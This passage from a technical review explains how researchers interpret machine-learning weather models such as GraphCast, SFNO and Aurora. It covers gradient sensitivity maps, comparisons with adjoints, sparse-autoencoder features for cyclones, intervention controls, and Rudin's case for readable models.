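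The software works through these factors from left to right and produces a value for each of about 76 million inputs. An analyst reads these values as 73 maps: five variables at 13 heights, plus eight other fields such as surface pressure. A positive value on the temperature map for 700 hPa, about 3 km up, means slightly warmer air there would strengthen the wind over the bay. To compare variables, the analyst uses the gradients for standardised inputs, which give the effect of a typical variation in each variable.

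The calculation took minutes on a single ordinary processor. Analysts can also answer coarser questions without gradients. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes altering one of GraphCast's 37 levels at a time, making a new five-day forecast, and measuring how far it departs from the original. Repeating this for 64 starting dates shows which heights matter to the forecast, but not which places.

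### Memory, linearity and lead time

A backward pass needs intermediate values from every forecast step, so longer forecasts take more memory. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) could go back 32 days, or 128 steps, on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. To reach that far, they used a small version of GraphCast with grid points one degree apart, which is too coarse to represent features such as thunderstorm clusters.

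A learned model's gradients are linear approximations, as an adjoint's are. Baño-Medina and colleagues write that the learned model's gradients, unlike an adjoint's, are free of linear assumptions. They are only partly right, in that backpropagation differentiates the complete network, whereas many adjoints come from a simplified version of a physics-based model.

To get around this, Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, change GraphCast's starting conditions by a small step along the gradient, rerun the forecast, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Because the aim is to reduce the forecast error, the total change still resembles the original sensitivity map with its signs reversed. However, the pattern shifts as the steps accumulate, and a single gradient does not capture that shift.

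Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid to ten days or more, while conventional adjoints are useful for only a few days. This longer range may partly reflect a flaw in the model. A 2023 study by Selz and Craig, cited by Baño-Medina and colleagues, found that tiny disturbances in a learned model grow more slowly than the butterfly effect requires. If GraphCast behaves similarly, its response will stay close to linear for longer than the atmosphere's does, and a ten-day sensitivity map could be correct for the model but misleading about the weather.

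### A moisture filament in Cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina and colleagues took their physical reference from a 2014 study of the same storm, which used the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy model, with cloud and rain processes included in the adjoint. In both maps, moisture sensitivity was strongest in a narrow filament within an atmospheric river that stretched from the Azores towards Iberia. Sensitivity was negative on either side of the filament, so a sharper contrast between moist and drier air would have strengthened the winds over the bay. The temperature maps followed the same line, and the wind maps shared an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal.

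The paper gives the filament's width as about 40 km, which is roughly one box of the adjoint's 45 km grid, so the exact figure means little. SFNO's pattern was coarser, even though SFNO has a finer grid.

The team then changed the starting conditions along SFNO's gradient by amounts typical of analysis errors, at most about 1 K in temperature and 1 m/s in wind. Kinetic energy in the area had exceeded 200 m²/s² in the original forecast. The change raised it by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the change lowered it by up to the same amount, so the response was nearly linear over 36 hours. The same change placed 20 degrees further west had little or no effect.

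These tests show that the map describes SFNO correctly. The evidence that SFNO responds as the atmosphere does comes from a comparison with the COAMPS adjoint, which the team calls purely qualitative. The two models started from different analyses and had different levels and variables. For example, the team had to compare relative humidity in SFNO with specific humidity in COAMPS.

The maps also had two odd features. First, SFNO was far more sensitive to geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, than to any other variable, and the team saw the same in two typhoons. This may be because the inputs are correlated, so a network can get much of the same information from either the pressure field or the winds. Second, more humidity high in the atmosphere strengthened the low-level wind, and the team knows of no physical reason for this.

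### A single point in the jet stream

Tian and colleagues tested whether the gradients of learned models are good enough for four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). 4D-Var repeatedly uses an adjoint to adjust the starting conditions until the forecast fits the observations. They chose a point in the core of a jet stream at 250 hPa, about 10 km up, on 1 January 2022. They calculated the sensitivity of the temperature at that point after one six-hour step and compared it with the sensitivity from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model.

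In a wind of 50 metres per second, air travels more than 1,000 km in six hours, so the temperature should depend mainly on conditions upstream. The MPAS-A adjoint showed a wave pattern upstream. GraphCast's temperature map was blank except for a strong spot at the target point. Its wind map had an upstream pattern of about the right strength, but with more noise and another spot at the target. Higgs and colleagues summarise the study as finding no physically expected upstream structure in GraphCast, which fits the temperature map in the 2024 preprint but not the wind map.

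The humidity sensitivities also extended upstream, but they were about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A, with large values above the jet. GraphCast's forward and backward derivatives agreed to 15 digits, so these results did not come from a calculation error.

The tenfold figure depends partly on the reference, the MPAS-A adjoint, which covers only the flow that the grid can resolve and leaves out processes such as convection. Moisture affects temperature largely through the heat released when it condenses, so an adjoint with incomplete cloud processes probably shows too little sensitivity to moisture. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem. The signal above the jet is harder to attribute to the reference, because the air there contains hardly any water vapour, and SFNO had a similar unexplained signal at high levels.

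They also tested NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses neural networks for the rest. Its sensitivity maps had recognisable upstream patterns but also noise at several heights, which the team attributes to the neural networks.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
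| Forecast quantity | Mean wind energy in a box | Temperature at one point |
| Lead time | 36 hours, six steps | 6 hours, one step |
| Weather | Rapidly strengthening cyclone | Jet stream |
| Reference adjoint | Includes clouds and rain | Resolved flow only |
| Purpose | Find what drives a storm | Adjust starting conditions |

Neither team varied these choices one at a time, but the learned model is probably not the main reason. Doyle and Lloveras show GraphCast's moisture sensitivities beside those of the COAMPS adjoint for a 2019 rainstorm in California. They report a correlation of 0.7 or more between learned and physics-based adjoints for over 100 cases, at lead times around 48 hours. But correlation doesn't measure overall magnitude, so a map with moisture sensitivities ten times too large could still have a correlation of 0.7. Doyle also worked on the 2014 adjoint study and the Xynthia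 comparison, so the favourable results come from overlapping teams.

The choice of target probably matters more. Averaging over about 500 grid points smooths out noise that would show at a single point. Extra steps can also hide a local fault. If 30% of a disturbance wrongly stayed in place during each step, the fault would be obvious after one step, but less than 0.1% (0.3⁶) would still be there after six. The storm may also have helped, because in the Lorenz-63 experiments of Higgs and colleagues, explanations came closer to the physics where small disturbances grew quickly, as they do in a deepening cyclone.

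Sensitivity maps need to be more accurate for 4D-Var than for finding the feature that drives a storm. A meteorologist can ignore scattered noise, but 4D-Var uses every value and would carry the noise into the starting conditions. The results are therefore compatible, because a learned model's map can show the right upstream feature and still be wrong about how strongly each variable matters, especially high in the atmosphere.

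Penny raises a more fundamental objection in slides for an ECMWF and European Space Agency workshop. Models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learn to predict the average outcome, and Penny argues that their gradients therefore suppress the growing disturbances that matter most. Doyle and Lloveras found that disturbances grew quickly along the jet when they changed GraphCast's starting conditions for Storm Pedro, which flooded parts of France in February 2026. Because they searched for the most effective changes, their result shows that GraphCast can amplify some disturbances, but not that it amplifies all those that would grow in the atmosphere.

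### Tracing a forecast to individual observations

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, learns to forecast directly from satellite and surface measurements rather than from a gridded analysis, so its sensitivity map has a value for each measurement. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) first examined a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the forecast was only weakly sensitive to microwave measurements from a satellite. By the end of training, a clear pattern had formed, with the highest sensitivity west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from.

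Laloyaux and colleagues also examined pressure forecasts for Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. For the 24-hour forecast, the most influential water-vapour measurements were slightly west of Ireland, around the storm. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they were further west, near the low-pressure systems present at the time. Laloyaux and colleagues take this as a sign that GraphDOP uses humidity to follow weather systems, though they concede that their comparison with how a physics-based model works is partly speculation. They did not compare these maps with an adjoint.

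A sensitive measurement is not necessarily one that improved the forecast. To estimate that, forecasting centres calculate the observation impact:

$$e(x_a)-e(x_b) \approx (x_a-x_b)\cdot\frac{g_a+g_b}{2}$$

Here *e* is the squared forecast error, *x_b* and *x_a* are the states before and after the system uses the observations, and *g_b* and *g_a* are the gradients of the error at those states. Suppose a forecast keeps its starting temperature and an observation reduces the error from 3 degrees to 1. The squared error falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The gradients are 6 and 2, which average 4, so the formula gives −2 × 4 = −8. Using only the first gradient would give −2 × 6 = −12.

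Laloyaux and colleagues conclude from the impact calculations that GraphDOP combines information from satellites and conventional instruments. Higgs and colleagues call the resulting ranking of observation types sensible. The ranking may not hold for the full GraphDOP, because the team trained this version on only some of the instruments. NOAA also uses backpropagation to calculate this kind of impact for its own model, OCELOT, according to slides by Gholoubi.

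### Correcting the starting conditions

Calculating observation impact requires the forecast error, which is known only after the weather has happened. Analysts can then also map the sensitivity of the error itself. *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025) does this for ConvCastNet, a learned model with grid points three degrees apart. Errors in the middle latitudes depended on upstream weather and sea-surface temperature, but hardly at all on the tropics.

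They checked this by replacing parts of the forecast with reanalysis data while the model was running. Correcting the tropics barely improved the mid-latitude forecasts, while correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer improved them substantially. The agreement suggests the maps describe ConvCastNet well. It doesn't show that the tropics are unimportant in reality, because a model with such a coarse grid may not capture how small tropical errors spread.

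Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's error gradients to change the starting conditions:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *L* is the squared difference between the forecast and the ERA5 reanalysis, and *η* sets the size of each step. Fitting a long forecast all at once is difficult because the gradients become complicated, so they started with two days and added three days at a time, taking dozens of steps at each stage.

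For 732 starting times in 2020, the changes reduced the ten-day squared error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The typical size of the error therefore fell by about 63%. In a subset of 61 cases optimised over 32 days, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. Further checks showed that smoothing does not explain the gains.

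The method used ERA5 data for the days being predicted, so none of these were real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time.

### Why a better forecast can come from a false correction

Suppose the true temperature is 10°C and rises to 12°C the next day, but a model always predicts a rise of only 1°C. From the true starting temperature, it forecasts 11°C. An analyst who adjusts only the starting temperature will raise it to 11°C to get a perfect forecast of 12°C. The starting temperature is now wrong, and a model that correctly adds 2°C would forecast 13°C from it.

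The analyst could instead correct the model's warming to 2 degrees, or combine a starting temperature of 10.5°C with 1.5 degrees of warming. Both give a forecast of 12°C, so the analyst cannot tell from the forecast error which is true.

Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the initial conditions they had optimised for GraphCast, to test whether the changes were compensating for GraphCast's own errors. In their earlier study of a 2021 heatwave, Pangu-Weather had improved about as much as GraphCast, which suggested that model error played little part. Over the larger sample, Pangu-Weather's average gain peaked at only 21%, on day four. Higgs and colleagues say that the method can identify systematic corrections to ERA5, but the weak transfer to Pangu-Weather suggests that many of the changes compensate for GraphCast's errors.

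In their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also allowed small corrections to GraphCast's fitted numbers. As in the temperature example, correcting only the model, or many combinations of the model and the starting conditions, improved the forecasts about as much as correcting only the starting conditions.

Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather to choose among changes to GraphCast's starting conditions. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they could change only GraphCast itself. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. The added requirement apparently moved many of the compensating changes out of the starting conditions and into GraphCast.

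The new starting conditions may therefore be closer to the truth, but agreement between the models does not prove it. Both models learned from ERA5, and the test covered only the height of the 500 hPa surface, also measured against ERA5. It could miss a fault shared by both models or one in ERA5 itself. A comparison with observations that ERA5 had not used would be a stronger test.

Small-scale noise is another source of false corrections. A learned model may smooth the noise away in its first step, so the noise has almost no effect on the forecast error. Vonich and Hakim had to add a separate penalty to keep it out of the corrections.

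### Sensitivity maps during a forecast shift

GeoXplain, software by Koprolin and colleagues for explaining Microsoft's Aurora model, makes sensitivity maps much easier to use. The user selects a forecast quantity and a region, sends the calculation to a computer with a suitable graphics processor, and views the result on an interactive map or globe. The user can switch between variables and heights, step through the forecast, and overlay the forecast winds or humidity. GeoXplain can show either gradients or attributions, and users need to know which they are viewing because a positive or negative value means something different in each.

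In a humidity forecast for Zurich, the patches of attribution near the city weakened at longer lead times, and stronger ones appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there towards Zurich, so the map is plausible, but Koprolin and colleagues caution that such visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. When they randomised Aurora's weights, the structure disappeared, as it should.

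A forecaster could use a sensitivity map to decide which upstream observations to watch. Suppose that, according to the map, an extra gram of vapour per kilogram of air along a filament would add 3 metres per second to tomorrow's wind. If new satellite data show that the filament is half a gram moister than in the model's starting state, the forecaster could expect about 1.5 metres per second more. The map could also help explain why the latest forecast differs from the previous one, because multiplying the sensitivities by the differences between the two starting states shows which regions account for most of the change. Both uses assume that the response is nearly linear. The first also assumes that the model gets the strength of the moisture effect right, which Tian and colleagues questioned.

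Most of the proposed uses are in research. Hakim (2026) lists studying predictability, generating unprecedented extreme events, and analyzing particular phenomena in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events*. Doyle and Lloveras suggest using the maps to decide where aircraft should take extra measurements. Their example is Storm Pedro, which came during a week with more than 20 research flights. However, they mapped the sensitivity of the forecast error, and the flight planners could not have known that error in advance.

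None of these studies gave sensitivity maps to forecasters on shift or compared forecasts made with and without the maps. Koprolin and colleagues plan to evaluate GeoXplain with weather or climate scientists, and they warn that explanations of long forecasts can require long waits.

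## Finding weather features inside a model

Gradient maps and attributions link a forecast to the model's inputs but do not describe the calculation in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that calculation by trying to find out what the numbers inside a network represent, such as a tropical cyclone, and how they affect the output. Most of this work on weather models has used GraphCast.

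GraphCast converts the weather on its grid into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh that covers the globe. Sixteen layers update these numbers by passing information between points, and a decoder turns the final set back into temperature, wind and other fields. A forecaster can read the input and output as weather maps, but not the numbers in between.

### Reading the layers as weather maps

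One way to see what a layer contributes is to stop the calculation after it and decode the result. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid. The decoder is designed for the last layer's output, so the team fitted a conversion, *Wx* + *b*, for each earlier layer, with the same *W* and *b* at every location.

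In all three models, the decoded forecast improved from layer to layer. The early layers mostly changed large-scale patterns, and the later ones added finer detail. Large weather systems had a realistic balance between wind and pressure throughout, while smaller ones came into balance only in later layers. But the fitted conversion may do some of the forecasting, so a decoded map can look more finished than the model's own calculation is at that layer.

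The 512 numbers are harder to interpret individually. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents free software for exploring them in GraphCast. The user circles a weather system on a map, and the software displays the numbers that are largest there. It also calculates principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most within the circle.

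For a trough of low pressure over North America in March 2016, the first component was negative to the west of each trough and positive to the east. The first component for a circle over the Sahel closely followed humidity near the ground. But two of the 512 numbers contributed strongly to both components, and one of these was also large over much of Africa for no obvious reason. Tempest and colleagues suggest that the two weather patterns may be physically related, or that a single number may have several unrelated meanings. They offer the software as a source of hypotheses for quantitative tests.

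### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate such mixed meanings. It rebuilds each list of 512 numbers from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a much larger set. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied the method to GraphCast in three steps.

They first ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from each ERA5 reanalysis state between 1979 and 2019 and collected 2.39 billion lists of internal numbers per layer. They concentrated on layer 8, halfway through the model.

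Next they trained the autoencoder. If *v* is the list at one node, it calculates

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b$$

Here *a* contains each feature's activation, or how strongly the feature is present. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's pattern of 512 numbers, and *v̂* is the rebuilt list. The version they examined most closely had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at a node.

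The third step was to compare where and when each feature was active with known weather. The autoencoder receives no labels such as "cyclone", so any label comes from this comparison.

Training has to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity, the use of few features at a time. A standard loss function, which Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, uses for another weather model, makes the trade-off explicit:

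$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activations. Suppose a single feature would rebuild a value of 3 exactly with an activation of 3. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 2.5, because the lower penalty outweighs the small error. If the value is only 0.4, the best activation is zero. The penalty therefore switches weak features off and shrinks strong ones. A larger λ leaves fewer features to interpret but makes the reconstruction of the list less accurate.

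With TopK, the analyst sets the number of active features directly, so the loss needs no such penalty. MacMillan and Ouellette minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert (v-\hat v)-\tilde v\rVert_2$$

where *ṽ* is an attempt to rebuild the remaining error from features that have long been inactive. The second term puts these "dead" features back to work. When the team varied *k* from 16 to 256, the error fell steadily as *k* rose. But 256 active features at every node would be almost as hard to interpret as the original 512 numbers, and no value of the loss indicates where to stop.

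### What the features follow

Many GraphCast features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One follows the band of heavy tropical rain near the equator, another is active over deserts in the early morning, and two follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no data on sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other inputs. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A feature for cold polar surfaces in winter would follow a similar yearly cycle.

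For extreme weather, the researchers used maps on which people had marked cyclones and atmospheric rivers from 2019 to 2021. They fitted a simple formula that converts one feature's activation at a node into the probability that the node lies in a cyclone. They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone and the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, which is substantial given that only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone. The best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01.

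This contrast shows that no single number identifies cyclones, but it overstates what the autoencoder adds, because a feature's activation is itself a weighted sum of all 512 numbers. A fairer comparison would be with a formula that can also weight all 512 to find cyclones. For atmospheric rivers, a single number scored 0.30, close to the best features, perhaps because these rivers are closely tied to water vapour. No feature corresponded well to blocking, the stalled high-pressure systems behind many heatwaves.

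Two studies from October 2026 looked at how features relate to a storm's properties. *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues) reports features that follow the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the model's layers. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues) covers 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 at 2,115 six-hourly times. The researchers trained five autoencoders from different random starting points for each of the 16 layers.

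In the main autoencoder for layer 8, one feature matched cyclone positions with a median F1 of 0.512, and its activation had a median rank correlation of 0.644 with the pattern of low pressure around the storm. The match varied over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian, F1 reached 0.846 when the storm was mature, but the feature was weak while Dorian was forming, when forecasters would most want an early sign. In the other four autoencoders, a different feature matched position best, with a median F1 as low as 0.345, so the main example is the most favourable of the five.

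Liu and colleagues estimated how many features a property is spread across by giving each feature a share *p* of the total score and calculating 1/Σ*p*², which equals 10 if ten features have equal shares. The result was about 19 features for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The last figure is probably too high, because a feature scored for intensity if its activation was closer to the storms' scaled intensity than zero would be. A feature with the same moderate activation in every storm could therefore score without tracking intensity.

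They also compared each layer's best position feature with the cyclone's location six hours later. In layers 1 to 7, the feature generally matched the current position at least as well as the later one, but from layer 8 onward it matched the later position better. This would be expected if the layers gradually move the storm towards its forecast position, and it fits the decoded maps of Beylich and colleagues.

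### From tracking a cyclone to forecasting one

A feature can track cyclones without GraphCast using it to forecast them. A cyclone changes wind, pressure and moisture together, so a feature for any of these will track it, even though later layers may not use that feature. Liu and colleagues therefore write that their results "establish correspondence rather than use". Researchers test for use by changing the feature's activation while the model is running and checking whether the forecast changes.

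MacMillan and Ouellette did this for Hurricane Ida, using a ten-day forecast that started on 28 August 2021, as the storm was rapidly intensifying. At every step, they multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They added back the part of each list that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the forecast. The hurricane's strength rose and fell with the activation. Ida kept roughly the same track and weakened after landfall at every setting except the highest, where the storm grew without limit.

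The changed storms also stayed close to a known physical balance. Around a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure gradient roughly balances the outward effects of the circulating wind and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

*Z* is the height of a pressure surface, *r* the distance from the eye, *v* the circulating wind, *g* gravity, and *f* a factor that depends on latitude. For moderate changes, the wind calculated from the pressure matched the wind in the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that later layers could restore the balance after almost any disturbance, so the match may reflect GraphCast as a whole more than the feature.

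The experiment shows that the forecast responds to the feature, which a correlation could not establish. But another change of the same size might also strengthen the storm, so the experiment does not show that the effect is specific to this feature. Cheon leaves the same question open for SONNY, a small global model. Adding a "heatwave" feature to its internal state in late June 2019 warmed the forecast for Europe by an average of 1.4°C, and the warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. But Cheon added the feature in the last full-width block, where little calculation remains, so many other directions might produce an equally proportional response. The abstract also mentions steering experiments for a typhoon feature, but the paper reports them only for the heatwave feature.

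### Controls for an intervention

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added controls to interventions on GraphCast. They studied seven rapidly intensifying cyclones and two features, one associated with convection and one with low-level rotation. They changed each activation *a* to

$$a' = a + (s-1)\max(a-a_{\mathrm{normal}},\,0)$$

where *a*_normal is the typical activation at that place and time of year without a storm. If the normal value is 1 and the current value is 5, a strength *s* of 0 restores the value to 1, and a strength of 2 raises it to 9.

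Restoring the convection feature to normal reduced the forecast fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and restoring the rotation feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Restoring control features that are active equally often around the globe reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms the control features had only about 2% of the convection group's activation, so there was almost nothing to remove, which makes the contrast less convincing. A random change of the same size as the real one is a stricter control, but Gu and Last ran it only for the convection group and left it out of their main comparison.

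Another control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models, perhaps because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. A GraphCast with random weights would also receive the low pressure and strong winds of a real cyclone as input.

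MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles come at least partly from the weather data. In a visual comparison, most of its 20 most active features were tied to fixed regions, while the trained model's looked more like weather. Fitting the cyclone formula to the untrained model's features would show how much of the F1 of 0.48 comes from GraphCast's training.

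The autoencoder needs a control too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of autoencoders for language models at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well for editing the model's output. In artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features. TopK, the type used for GraphCast, found 43%. All four mostly found the most common features, so an autoencoder for weather may well miss patterns specific to rare storms.

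An intervention can also miss a representation that the model uses if the autoencoder has split it among several features. Suppressing one feature may change little because the others carry the same information, just as shuffling one of two duplicate predictors can understate their importance. In GraphCast, single features represented cyclones less well when the autoencoder had more than 4,096 features, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that these larger autoencoders had learned separate cyclone features for different ocean basins.

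Changing a whole group of related features would guard against this. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which differ between training runs still tend to lie within the same few dimensions of a model's internal state. This offers some support for working with groups, because an analyst could look for a stable group even where no single feature is stable.

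### Finding faults and correcting storms

Developers can already use these methods to look for side effects of a model's design. Some GraphCast features stay at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather. Gu and Last confirmed this by rotating the weather around the globe and checking that the features did not move with it. Setting one of these features to zero raised the two-day forecast error in 500 hPa height by 19%, averaged over six starting dates. Doing the same to a comparable feature that was not tied to the mesh had almost no effect.

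They conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without having a physical meaning. However, zero is an unusual value for a feature that is always active at the same nodes, so setting it to zero may have harmed the forecast partly by giving the later layers an unfamiliar input. Replacing the activation with its average would show whether GraphCast depends on the feature's variations or only on its constant presence.

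Developers might also use features to correct known faults, such as GraphCast's tendency to make cyclones too weak. When Gu and Last amplified the convection feature by the best amount for each of seven storms, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51%, but they found those amounts by comparing the forecasts with what had happened. They then chose the amount for each storm using only the other six storms. The table gives the median error in hPa.

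| Correction | Best amount for each storm | Amount chosen from the other six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average past error added to the forecast | – | 2.3 |

Without hindsight, the convection correction made the median forecast worse, but the rotation correction still helped. The simple statistical correction did slightly better than the rotation correction, but it adjusts only the reported pressure, whereas amplifying a feature changes the whole forecast storm. All the errors are relative to ERA5, which puts the central pressures of these storms more than 40 hPa too high, so a forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would still make the storms far too weak.

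The choice of storms is a greater obstacle to using the correction in real time, because all seven intensified rapidly and a forecaster does not know in advance which storms will. Amplifying rotation in every storm could produce false alarms, so a test would have to include many storms that stayed weak.

Forecasters would also need features for the models they use. According to McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, most learned models under development at forecasting centres are graph networks like GraphCast, so the method could work for them too. Each model would need its own features, though, because even two autoencoders trained on the same layer of GraphCast number and divide the features differently. A centre would have to find, label and test the features again whenever it retrained its model, and then calculate them quickly enough for each forecast.

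A cyclone feature would be more useful to forecasters if it indicated when the forecast was likely to be wrong. Even a well-tested feature adds little if it is active only where the forecast map already shows a cyclone. Gu and Last propose testing whether a feature's activity in the unmodified forecast predicts how much amplification a storm needs. If it does, a centre could warn forecasters that GraphCast is probably underestimating a particular storm, without altering the forecast.

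## Models built to be readable and explanations by example

A developer can choose a model that people can read directly instead of explaining an opaque model after training. A developer can also explain a forecast by example, by finding past cases that the model treats as similar.

### The argument for readable models

The best-known argument for the first approach is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever possible. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, but much of her reasoning also applies to storm warnings.

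Rudin first argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also reproduce the model's output while using different inputs. For example, a model that predicts reoffending may use only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Someone could then imitate its predictions with a rule based on race and wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

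Another argument for readable models is that users can check what information the model leaves out. Rudin suspects that many US judges who use a risk score called COMPAS do not know it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Similarly, a forecaster who sees two storms about to merge needs to know whether a hail probability already takes this into account.

The first point applies best to methods like LIME, which fit a simpler model to imitate the original. A gradient is incomplete rather than wrong, because it is not meant to imitate the model. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, giving the example of two heatmaps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. The heatmaps look essentially the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

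Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that when data are limited, many different models are often similarly accurate, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. The storm models of Flora and colleagues fit this idea, since they kept nearly all their skill with most of their 113 predictors removed.

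### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tables of meaningful predictors, such as storm attributes. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains and that it makes no sense to simplify a model by selecting a few pixels. A global forecast model has an even larger input than an image model, and none of the readable models discussed below attempts a global forecast.

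Physics-based global models are not fully readable either. Higgs and colleagues point out that any sufficiently complex model can be hard to interpret. A meteorologist can read each of the equations but cannot tell from them why tomorrow's cyclone deepens, which is why adjoints are useful.

Rudin proposes that organisations should not use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. This rule would probably change little for global forecasts. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This would take little work for storm-hazard models, and forecasters would learn how much skill they gain by accepting an opaque one.

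A readable model can also mislead. The coefficients of Flora and colleagues' hail model show a backwards effect of 3–5 km reflectivity, which is true of the model but not of real storms. A model can also be too large to read in practice. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can consider only about seven items at once, far fewer than a list of 113 coefficients.

### A scoring rule for rapid intensification

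Rapid intensification of tropical cyclones is a good test of Rudin's argument because small statistical models are still useful for forecasting it. It is usually defined as a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that ECMWF's global learned model misses these events completely, with an average wind error of 71.1 knots. A simple correction reduces the error to 20.9 knots, close to the 20.1 knots of the official forecasts. According to *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (2025), statistical schemes estimate the probability of rapid intensification better than high-resolution physics-based models do.

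Higgs and colleagues describe one such scheme, for the western North Pacific, as a count of favourable predictors. It is slightly more complicated than that. Horinouchi, Yanase and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical prediction of tropical cyclone rapid intensification with an explainable AI*, calculate a score from yes-or-no conditions on twelve predictors:

$$S = \sum_k w_k B_k$$

Here *Bₖ* is 1 if the storm meets condition *k* and 0 otherwise, and *wₖ* is the condition's weight. A condition can combine several predictors, such as moderate current wind, weak shear and a warm ocean. Another formula converts the score to a probability.

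The conditions come from a method that its developer describes in Fujitsu's *Wide Learning*. It searches all combinations of the data items and keeps those that matter for the prediction. The published scheme has 73 conditions, 18 for rapid intensification and 55 against. That is too many to remember, but a forecaster needs to look only at those the current storm meets.

The conditions can also represent cases where a moderate value of a predictor most favours rapid intensification. For example, a weak storm may be too disorganised to intensify rapidly, while a very strong one has little room left to strengthen. A weighted sum of the raw predictors cannot represent this, and Horinouchi and colleagues suggest that doing so well is key to good predictions.

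They also calculate how much each predictor contributed to a storm's score. This requires a rule for dividing the credit when several predictors jointly meet a condition, the same problem that Shapley values address. So although the list of conditions comes directly from the model, a ranking of single predictors again depends on the rule chosen.

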